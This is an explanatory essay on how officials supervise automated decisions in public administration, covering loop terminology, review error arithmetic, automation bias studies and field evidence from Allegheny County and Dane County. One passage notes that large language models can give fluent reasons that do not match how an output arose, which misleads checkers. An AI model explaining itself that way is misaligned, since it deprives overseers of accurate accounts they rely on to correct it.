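# Human supervision of automated decisions in public administration: in the loop, on the loop, and the human reserve

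## Automated decisions and the positions a person can hold

Public authorities now use software to help make many decisions about benefits, fines and licences. The software may only sort applications, or it may issue the decision itself. Human supervision means that officials check individual decisions before they take effect, monitor the system while it runs, or reserve certain decisions for themselves. The terms for these roles come from law, engineering and the military, and they are not fully consistent with one another.

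### One application, from form to notice

An imaginary benefits office handles 10,000 applications a month, about 500 each working day. One comes from a woman who has lost her job and wants a monthly housing allowance. When she submits the online form, the office's server issues a receipt, and a program compares her stated income with tax records and her address with the population register. Another program sends complete, simple files to one queue and files with gaps or contradictions to another. A third may give her file a score, such as the estimated probability that she has left out some income. The office then has to establish the facts, apply the law to them and set the amount. Software can draft this decision for an official to sign, or issue it without anyone's signature. Finally, the office sends her a notice with the outcome, the reasons and the deadline for an appeal.

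Most of this is ordinary practice. In *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*, a chapter of a Spanish administrative law textbook, Cerrillo Martínez (2026) lists issuing receipts, checking application data and scanning paper documents among the tasks that machines are already expected to do under Spain's procedure act. Some Spanish authorities also use programs that work through other programs' screens as a clerk would (robotic process automation) to handle licences for café terraces or to find tourist flats missing from the official register. He also reports that a state centre dating from 2007 has automatically processed more than 20 million speeding reports.

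Sorting and scoring look clerical beside the decision itself. They still settle who waits, and whose file an official opens with suspicion.

### Who decides, and how much the law leaves open

A fully automated decision is an administrative decision that a system issues with no official directly taking part. Spain has had a similar statutory definition since 2015. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers any act that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without the direct intervention of a public employee. Officials are still indirectly involved, because they have chosen the system and approved its rules. Some jurists doubted that an act with no natural person behind it could count as an administrative act, since the traditional theory of administrative bodies seemed to require one. Cerrillo Martínez reports that most jurists now accept that it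 can, given what the statute provides.

An assisted decision is one that an official takes with the help of a system's score, recommendation or draft. By his account, this is the most common use of artificial intelligence in administration. The distinction between assisted and fully automated decisions is one of legal form, and practice can depart from it. If an official signs every draft without reading it, the decisions are still formally assisted, even though they are automated in practice.

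Powers also differ in how much the law leaves open. Suppose the housing allowance is due to anyone who has lived in the municipality for a year and earns less than a set amount. Once the office knows the facts, the law fixes the outcome, so this is a rule-bound power (in Spanish, *potestad reglada*). Now suppose the woman falls two weeks short of the year because she was nursing her mother elsewhere, and the law adds that the office may pay in cases of special hardship. This is a discretionary power, which lets the authority choose between lawful outcomes on grounds the law does not fix. A single application can involve both powers, so an office cannot always divide its work into cases for machines and cases for people.

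### Written rules and learned patterns

"AI in government" covers very different kinds of systems. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) separate systems wherever a technical difference changes what officials and citizens can do, such as inspect the logic or contest the result. They first distinguish rules that programmers write from rules that a program derives from past cases.

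Benefits-eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California use written rules. Their failures typically came from errors in coding those rules, which made the software depart from the policy it was meant to carry out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania uses a learned model, a logistic regression that its developers fitted to historical child-welfare records. It gives families a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect.

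Written rules can still be complicated or unfair. Thousands of them can interact in ways no official can follow. Rystrøm and colleagues also give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule does not mention sex, but it may exclude women on maternity leave.

An official can check a written rule against the statute and ask whether the income threshold is the right one, but a learned score has no such rule behind it. In a simple regression like Allegheny's, an auditor can at least read the weights and see which variables raise a score. Even experts cannot read a deep neural network this way, so auditors have to test its behaviour from outside. Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, can also mislead a checker by producing fluent reasons for an output that do not match how the output came about. New York City's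 MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Agentic systems, which carry out a chain of steps towards a goal with little prompting, again change what humans supervise. How the system carries out the whole process matters more than whether one output is correct, and Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to include watching and interrupting the system while it runs.

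### In, on, over and out of the loop

In control engineering, a loop is a cycle of measuring, acting and measuring again. For example, a thermostat measures the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures the temperature again. Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands in relation to such a cycle.

| Position | What the person does | In the benefits office |
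|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves, changes or rejects each output before it takes effect | An official, the reviewer, opens each of the day's 500 drafts and signs or alters it |
| On the loop | Watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene or stop it | Decisions go out unsigned; an official, the monitor, follows refusal rates and complaints and can halt the run |
| Over the loop | Decides whether to use the system, for what, and under which rules | The director lets the system grant allowances but not refuse them |
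| Out of the loop | Nothing while the system runs | Decisions go out and nobody watches |

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output. "Over the loop" has the least settled meaning of the four terms, and some writers use it as a synonym for "on the loop".

The division of labour between people and machines is older than the phrases now used to describe it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people to set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines did whatever could become routine. His evidence was thin, as he admitted. He had logged his own working time in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He also left to people the very rare situations for which no program has a routine, because many small probabilities often add up to one too large to neglect.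 People still give that reason for keeping somebody near an automated system. Licklider thought it worse when designers tried to automate everything and left operators with whatever proved infeasible to automate.

The phrase "in the loop" was in technical use by 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without (DiNapoli 2026, *The End of the Loop*). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank 1978) replaced this two-way division with a scale. It studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where a computer could manage short stretches of a task and a person stepped in now and then to redirect it or take over.

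Their scale has ten levels. At the first, the person does everything. From the second to the fourth, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At the fifth, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to object and then acts. At the seventh, it acts first and reports afterwards. It reports only on request at the eighth and only when its own program calls for a report at the ninth. At the tenth, it acts without regard to the person. The loop terms blur in the middle of the scale, because the computer needs the person's consent up to the fifth level but treats silence as consent at the sixth. The benefits office would be working at the sixth level if it sent out every draft that nobody had stopped by five o'clock.

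In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, replaced the single scale with a separate one for each of four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one task and much less so in another. Separate scales describe the woman's application better than a single number would, because the office may collect her tax data with no human help and still leave the hardship question entirely to an official.

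Soon after the original scale appeared, researchers were writing about how its upper levels affect a person's job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The terms entered public debate through discussion of weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, divided robotic weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that deliver it under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It also counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop, a qualification that matters far beyond weapons. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer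 who favoured fully autonomous weapons, agreed that an operator who merely rubber-stamps an attack provides no effective oversight.

The US Defense Department issued its own directive in the same year and drew the boundary differently. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons that a person supervises, so the same machine could be "on the loop" in one vocabulary and "autonomous" in the other. A later chapter on weapons, *Staying in the loop* (2016), proposes to avoid this disagreement by classifying systems by level of human supervisory control instead of degree of autonomy.

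The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI brought the terms into civilian policy with its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group distinguished between a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. The person in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it, which is close to "over the loop" as defined above. The group said that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It also counted intervention during a system's design as being on the loop, a much broader use of the term than a person monitoring a system on a screen.

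### Where to draw the loop

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to abandon the loop terms, partly because a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the process is defined as driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because she steers and switches the system on and off. If it is defined as keeping the distance, the same driver is on the loop, because the system does that.

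Public offices have the same problem. Suppose the benefits office lets its system grant 400 of the day's 500 applications and send the other 100 to officials to decide. The office could truthfully say that a person reviews every refusal, but no person is in the loop when the system sorts the applications. Officials may not see a sorting error in time, whether it puts an eligible applicant in the slow queue or pays an ineligible one.

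DiNapoli also complains that the terms set no standard for the quality of the involvement. A person in the loop may have studied the file or just clicked a button. Lawyers have tried to fill this gap with "meaningful human involvement", which requires someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. He also worries that focusing on the loop draws attention away from the people who earlier chose the data and wrote the specification, and tempts policymakers to place a person at the end of a badly designed process and call it safe.

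Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen go further in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021). They argue that the loop is the entire system, including its sensors, data and code, and that no single person can understand all of it, let alone intervene meaningfully. This is persuasive for the complex military systems they mostly have in mind, but less so for a hand-coded eligibility calculator, where an official with the statute and a pocket calculator can often find the mistake. DiNapoli's point about drawing the loop applies to both. The terms can still be useful, but anyone who uses them should say which decision the loop encloses.

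### Whether a machine may decide, and how people watch it

Loop terminology also conflates two separate questions, limitation and supervision. Limitation concerns whether a machine may take a given decision at all. The human reserve, which the jurist Juli Ponce Solé brought into Spanish administrative law, is a limitation because it legally reserves a class of decisions for people and so forbids their full automation. Supervision concerns how people watch a machine that is allowed to decide, or help decide, and what they can do when it goes wrong. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act mainly concern supervision.

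An authority can comply with the legal limits on automation and still lack adequate human supervision. A benefits office might lawfully automate every rule-bound grant and still need a monitor, because one outdated income table would put the same error into hundreds of decisions in a day. Or a statute might reserve hardship payments for officials, but if they signed whatever draft appeared on the screen, the system would in effect make the decisions.

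Stanislav Petrov's case involves both limitation and supervision. In 1983 Petrov was serving in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, where his job was to alert the leadership if the data pointed to a nuclear attack. When the warning system reported one, Petrov, who knew something of the system's limits, correctly judged the alarm to be a malfunction. The system was limited in that it sent its output to people and did not order a launch itself. Petrov supervised it by checking the alarm. Carnegie Council presents him as a human in the loop, but he could equally be described as on the loop, because he was watching a system that ran by itself.

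People remember this case because it ended well, and a single case can't show how often a person in his position would catch a false alarm. But it does show what he had to work with, which according to Leins and Kaspersen was technical understanding, the power to override the system and 30 minutes to use them. An official at the benefits office who reviewed all 500 drafts alone in an eight-hour day, without a break, would have just under a minute for each.

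## In the loop: reviewing each decision before it takes effect

A reviewer with one minute per file can do little more than glance at the draft. The way an office sets up the review also matters. Two offices may both promise that a person approves every decision, but their reviews can differ so much that the promise means little in one of them.

### At the reviewer's desk

Suppose the system has drafted a refusal of the woman's housing allowance because of the two missing weeks of residence. The reviewer may see only the draft and an "approve" button. She may also see the facts the system used, such as the date in the population register. Or she may have the whole file, including the letter about the woman's mother, which gives grounds for a hardship payment. If the system did not detect those grounds and the reviewer does not open the letter, she will miss them however carefully she reads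 the draft.

The office also chooses when the reviewer sees the system's draft. It can show her the draft first, with the file a click away, which is quicker. Or it can show her the file first and reveal the draft only after she has committed to her own view.

Reviewing 500 drafts at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven officials. An office that assigns one official to review them all in a day is choosing to allow about one minute per draft, even if its written procedures require a longer review.

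The reviewer's powers also matter. She may be able to approve the draft, change the amount, reject the draft, ask the applicant for a missing document or pass the file to a colleague. If approval takes one click while an override takes a page of reasons and a supervisor's signature, a busy reviewer has an incentive to approve drafts she disagrees with.

Finally, the office has to record at least the system's original output, the reviewer's decision and her reasons. It also helps to log how long she had the file open and which documents she looked at. If the final decision overwrites the system's output, nobody can find out later how often reviewers changed it. Even a complete count of overrides does not show which ones were good.

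Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either would alone. An agency that promises to review every case assumes that its reviewers can provide at least error detection.

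### The arithmetic of a second look

An extra check sounds as though it could only help. It can also do damage, because reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right.

Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. The errors that survive review come to p(1 − d), and the errors that reviewers add come to (1 − p)f. The error rate after review is the sum of the two:

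p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate would be p. Review lowers that rate only if reviewers correct more errors than they create, that is, if pd is greater than (1 − p)f.

In an example with invented figures, an office handles 10,000 cases. Its system drafts the wrong decision in 5 per cent of them, and reviewers correct 40 per cent of those drafts.

| | System errors left | Errors that reviewers add | Wrong decisions |
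|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewers overturn 3% of right drafts | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Reviewers overturn 1% of right drafts | 300 | 95 | 395 |

Reviewers who wrongly overturn 3 in 100 correct drafts leave the office worse off than if it had no review, because the break-even point in this example is about 2.1 per cent. That point depends on the system's error rate. If a new version gets only 1 per cent of cases wrong and reviewers still correct 40 per cent of the errors, the break-even point falls to about 0.4 per cent. A useful review can therefore become harmful when the software improves, even if the reviewers work as they did before.

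In other words, more than half of all overrides must be right. In the bad case above, reviewers override 485 decisions and are right in 200, or 41 per cent. A manager who saw only the total number of overrides might think the review was working well.

The average error rate also hides differences between cases. Suppose the system errs in 1 per cent of 8,000 simple cases and 21 per cent of 2,000 hard ones, which again makes 500 errors. With the careless reviewers (f = 3 per cent), review raises the errors among the simple cases from 80 to about 286 and lowers those among the hard cases from 420 to about 299. If the same people reviewed only the hard cases, the office would make about 379 wrong decisions, compared with 585 if they reviewed every case and 500 if they reviewed none. Reviewing everything can therefore be the worst option, although it is the easiest to defend in public.

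This arithmetic has two limits. First, it counts every error as equally bad, though refusing rent money to a family that is entitled to it does more harm than overpaying someone by ten euros. An office can correct for this by weighting the errors, which may reverse the answer. The second limit is harder to get around, because the formula works only if somebody can say which outputs are wrong. That is possible, at least in principle, for the one-year residence rule. For the hardship payment, two careful officials could lawfully reach different results, so d and f lose much of their meaning.

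### Why reviewers miss errors, and whose errors they miss

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers d. People either act on bad advice or fail to act because the system gave no warning. The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, raises f, because people reject sound advice when it comes from a system. Which tendency is likely to dominate depends on the type of task and the level of automation, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Its review of earlier research adds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while social accountability, or having to answer to other people for one's choices, reduces automation bias.

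A set of Dutch survey experiments tested automation bias in a public-sector setting. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no automation bias, since participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This comparison cannot show whether participants followed both too readily.

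The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. It may be worse for a review process than plain deference. If reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong refusals in one group and 20 per cent in another of the same size, the office will measure an average of 40 per cent, which looks respectable, even though the reviews widen the gap between the groups.

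The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran this study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect may also be less stable than it appeared in the second experiment, and one null result from an unusual time is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

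In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) examined whether overseers notice when a system's advice discriminates. In an experiment, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with a system's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own biases still had an effect. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

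These were private-sector staff, and an official with a legal duty of equal treatment might behave differently. But the same problem can arise in any office, because a reviewer sees one applicant at a time and discrimination usually shows in the comparison between many. A recommendation to refuse a particular woman may look reasonable on her file.

### Before or after

The timing of the system's support also matters. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments in which participants judged a series of defendants for various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers varied whether the support came before or after participants made their own judgement. Incorrect support made judgements less accurate, particularly when participants saw it first.

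A likely explanation is that someone who sees the output first reads the file to check it. If the output is "refuse", she looks for reasons it might be wrong and agrees if she finds none in the minute she has. Someone who decides before seeing the output has to explain to herself why it differs from her own judgment. However, Agudo and colleagues simulated the whole process, and a person judging a few invented defendants is in a different position from an official on her four-hundredth file.

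*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did not reach synergy, the most demanding of the three forms of oversight. It did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to produce a gain where people were stronger, but where AI was stronger, the combination tended to do worse than AI alone. There were losses on tasks in which people made decisions, while results were better on tasks in which they created something.

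An office that has an accurate system and is considering adding a reviewer should be concerned by the first comparison. As the break-even point shows, when the system makes fewer errors, a reviewer has fewer to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. The second comparison is somewhat reassuring if the office is instead giving an experienced official a new tool. The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's models, and cover many fields, so their average is not a reliable estimate of d and f for a benefits office.

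### A score can change the policy

A reviewer stops some errors and lets others through. Receiving a risk score may also change how an official makes decisions, even about people whose risk she estimates correctly.

One early hint of this came from an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk score made them more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. The score may have changed the judges' estimates of risk, or it may have changed how much weight they gave to risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between these explanations.

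Green and Chen recruited people in the United States through an online work platform in May 2020 and kept the results of the 2,140 who passed their checks. Half worked on cases of pretrial release, and half on applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. Some predicted each person's risk, from 0 to 100 per cent, and others made the yes-or-no decision. Green and Chen kept these two tasks separate because asking deciders to estimate risk would have prompted them to think about it. They used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk that deciders perceived.

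The scores improved predictions in both settings. In the loan setting they also lowered average perceived risk from 38.5 per cent to 24.3 per cent. Even so, the rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who saw a score had become more averse to risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 per cent chance with it.

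Green and Chen used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the scores had improved the predictions without changing how people weighed risk. Rejections would have fallen to about 15 per cent. With people's added caution included, they came to about 23 per cent, so the caution cancelled the benefit of better information.

The results were more mixed in the pretrial setting. The score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, so they detained fewer low-risk defendants and more high-risk ones. Detention fell slightly overall, and decisions matched later outcomes a little better. But white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, and in the simulations the change in how participants weighed risk widened the gap between the two groups' detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

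Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score gave risk more weight in their decisions than those who had not, but they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, so an office could not have discovered the shift by asking its reviewers.

The participants were lay people who spent about 19 minutes on a web task, so the result may not hold for officials. Green and Chen concede this and argue that judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same biases in other research, which makes the result plausible for officials but does not establish it. The data are also six years old, but the mechanism does not depend on the age of the model, because participants saw a number between 0 and 100 and a better model would still produce one.

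The finding is more troubling for discretionary powers than a high error rate would be. Parliament may have created a hardship payment so that officials would help people whose cases look risky on paper. If a fraud score next to each name makes officials more cautious in every case, the policy has changed without anyone voting on it or overriding anything.

### When the output is a written assessment

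When a system gives a case a score, the reviewer can read the documents in the file and check whether the score fits them. A system built on a large language model can instead condense 60 pages of letters, payslips and case notes into a one-page summary with a recommendation. Unless the reviewer opens the file, she knows the case only from that summary.

Such a page can contain three kinds of error. It may state something false, such as the wrong rent, or omit something, such as the letter about the woman's mother. Its wording may also bias the reader even when every statement is true. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give the example of a text that describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" where another's would be "distressed". An auditor can compare two groups' average scores in an afternoon, but must read closely to find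 a pattern like this across thousands of summaries.

Relins and Birks, who write about policing, make the most radical argument against case review in a July 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They argue that keeping a human in the loop is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks people propose giving to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that users can direct with written instructions to attempt almost any task.

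They think review can work for narrow tools, which do one defined job with a known error rate, such as matching two faces. The officer does not have to redo the tool's work. She brings in context that the tool lacks and decides whether its output makes sense. But a general-purpose model that writes a case assessment does the officer's own analytical work. To find a mistake in the assessment, she needs to know the correct analysis already or work it out herself. If she already knows it, the assessment is redundant, and if she does not, checking it properly means doing the work that the system was supposed to save. An authority can therefore save more work only by giving up some oversight.

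They add that fluent prose is hard to resist. The quality of the reasoning in a colleague's report is some guide to the quality of its conclusion, but this is not so with language models, whose stated reasons may not be the real ones. They also cite a set of experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is a real warning about persuasion, but because those methods changed how persuasive the models were, the results are weak evidence about the reliability of a routine case summary.

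The main argument's weak point is its claim that a reviewer needs the whole correct analysis to find an error. Checking a statement often takes much less work than producing it. If the draft gives the rent as 640 euros and links to page 2 of the lease, the reviewer can check the figure in seconds without forming any view on the application as a whole. Omissions and slant are harder to catch. She can verify the sentence "the file contains no evidence of hardship" only by reading the file, and she needs her own impression of the case to notice a slanted account. The argument is therefore strongest against free-form assessments that depend on selection and emphasis, and much weaker against drafts that consist of statements with a visible source.

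"Incoherent" is also too strong, because careful review reduces the time saved without eliminating it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an official needs 40 minutes to read a long file and 20 to write it up. If she still reads the file and lets the system do the writing, the office saves somewhat less than 20 minutes, which may be a good reason to buy the software. If she reads only the summary, the office saves nearly an hour but has hardly any review left. The office cannot count the hour in its budget and also claim careful reading as a safeguard, and Relins and Birks are right to attack that combination.

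Redundancy is sometimes worthwhile. When an official and a system analyse a hard case independently and disagree, the disagreement is useful information. For the most serious decisions, an authority might want to pay for both analyses to improve quality, but it could then no longer present the project as a way to save money.

Relins and Birks judge narrow tools more favourably than the evidence supports. Green and Chen's participants saw a single number from a model whose accuracy they had read about, which is the kind of output that is supposed to make review workable. They were free to use it as they liked, and it changed their decisions in ways they did not recognise. General-purpose systems make human review worse in several respects, but review of narrow tools was never as sound as the comparison suggests.

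Relins and Birks observe that authorities often ask for closer scrutiny only where the stakes are high, and a summary rarely looks high-stakes when someone writes it. The stakes become high when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. If the benefits office reviews decisions but treats the summaries behind them as clerical work, its review comes too late. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are methods for evaluating it on the particular tasks, and to prefer a narrow tool wherever one will do. The second recommendation is easy to accept for the residence rule, which a few lines of ordinary code can apply.

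### Making the review worth having

Given the results on order, the natural remedy is to have the reviewer judge first. She reads the file and records a provisional decision before seeing the draft. If her decision differs from the draft, she must explain why she keeps or changes it. This protects her judgement, but it no longer saves the office any work, because she does the full review herself.

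An office can get part of the benefit from a sample. Each day, an official could decide 25 of the 500 files, drawn at random, without seeing the system's drafts. At ten minutes each, this would take about half a working day. A second official can settle the cases where the first official and the system disagree. After a month, the office would have about 500 such files from which to estimate how often the system is wrong, which it would otherwise have to learn from the vendor.

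The sample gives p but not the other two numbers, which describe how reviewers behave when they see a draft. To measure those, the office can mix test cases into the ordinary work, using both right and wrong drafts whose correct outcome it already knows. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

Small batches of test cases give imprecise estimates of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 4 of 10 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent. With 40 out of 100, it narrows to roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Wrongful overturns are rarer and need even larger samples. Among 100 correct drafts, an f of 1 per cent and an f of 3 per cent differ by only two files, but that difference decided whether review helped or harmed in the worked example. The planted errors also have to resemble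 the ones the system makes, because a reviewer who catches an allowance of 64,000 euros may still miss a letter that the summary left out.

Such tests are worth repeating because d may fall as the reviewer gets used to a system that is nearly always correct. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece that draws on his own experiments, reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers and were then less able to detect even obvious errors when those systems went wrong. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If he is right, a test in the first week would overstate how well the reviewer will detect errors later.

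Interface design can help with some of this. A screen can link each statement in a draft to the page it came from, list the documents the system did not use, and put the evidence above the recommendation. Adding an explanation is a less certain remedy, and reviewers will mostly not read one that takes longer to check than the file itself. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when engaging with the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

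For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, split across two exercises, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the system was weak, or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. They also wanted clear responsibilities, some insight into the system's strengths and weaknesses, a contribution that mattered, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small and did not measure whether any of this catches more errors. But they bear on whether a competent person will keep doing the job attentively for years, which the formula leaves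 out. Drawing on earlier work, Faas and colleagues hold that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own state (she can't be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

None of these measures works if a reviewer has a target of 500 files a day. Protected time means that the office sets the number of files according to how long a proper review takes, and that a reviewer who stops to read a letter doesn't fall behind her colleagues. Spatola blames productivity targets and scarce time for much of what others describe as individual bias, which fits the earlier findings on time pressure. Few offices can hire ten more reviewers, so the realistic way to make time is to review only the cases where the system errs most. If officials in the benefits office reviewed only the hardest fifth of the day's applications, one person would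 have nearly five minutes for each, which is still short for a long file but enough to open the applicant's letter.

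## What override records from public agencies show

An office that records the system's output and the reviewer's decision for each case can calculate its override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers do not follow. The rate does not show which overrides were right, and even an office that knew which were right could not judge its reviewers' performance from the rate.

Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases and override 100 of them, a rate of 1 per cent. In each office, 90 overrides correct a mistake and 10 replace a right decision with a wrong one. In the first office the system was wrong in 100 cases, so the office ends up with 20 wrong decisions. In the second the system was wrong in 1,000 cases, and the office ends up with 920. A low override rate can therefore mean a good system or inattentive reviewers. To tell which, an auditor would have to check some of the 9,900 cases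 that nobody changed, because the overrides are equally good in both offices.

Records from bail and child protection have a further limitation, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A useful field study therefore needs comparable cases that people decided differently, or decided with different information in front of them.

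### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County produced such a comparison by accident. Call workers at its child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care reached 18 out of 20, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval.

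The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been feeding zeros into the model. Researchers could calculate the correct scores, and in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared them with the scores workers had seen, using 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

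After the tool was introduced, workers still investigated about 45 per cent of reports, but their choices matched its score more closely than before. They did not always follow it, and they screened in 66 per cent of the reports with the mandatory label but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake.

Call workers were better at spotting risks that the score had missed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of investigations in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second. This is good evidence that the call workers had noticed real signs of risk.

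The fault had corrupted the score but not the workers' other sources. The workers had heard the call and could still look up a family's correct history in the county's data system. They had also learned to do the job without a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that all three conditions helped, but the researchers only studied past events, so they could not test each condition separately. It is also unclear whether staff who joined after 2016 would do as well.

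Workers still screened in 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled reports. Some of those families may have needed an investigation because of what the caller said, and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction, so this figure is not an error rate. The study also had no comparison group of workers who handled similar calls at the same time without a score. The county appears to have kept the approach. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that supports the county's screening decisions.

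### Agreement that would have happened anyway

Dane County, Wisconsin, set up a group without scores. Soon after an arrest, a judge (formally a court commissioner) decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment informs this decision by using age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

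From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and length of time in the area.

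Staff calculated every recommendation, including those the judge never saw, so researchers could also count how often her decisions differed from the unseen ones. The percentages below are based on the counts for 1,891 first hearings in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
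| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All disagreements | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

The judge agreed with the tool about three times out of four when she saw its recommendation and about 70 per cent of the time when she didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If the county had published only the first figure, she would have seemed to be following the tool whenever they agreed. Most agencies have no figures for decisions made without the recommendation, so they can't tell a reviewer who defers to the system from one who happens to share its view.

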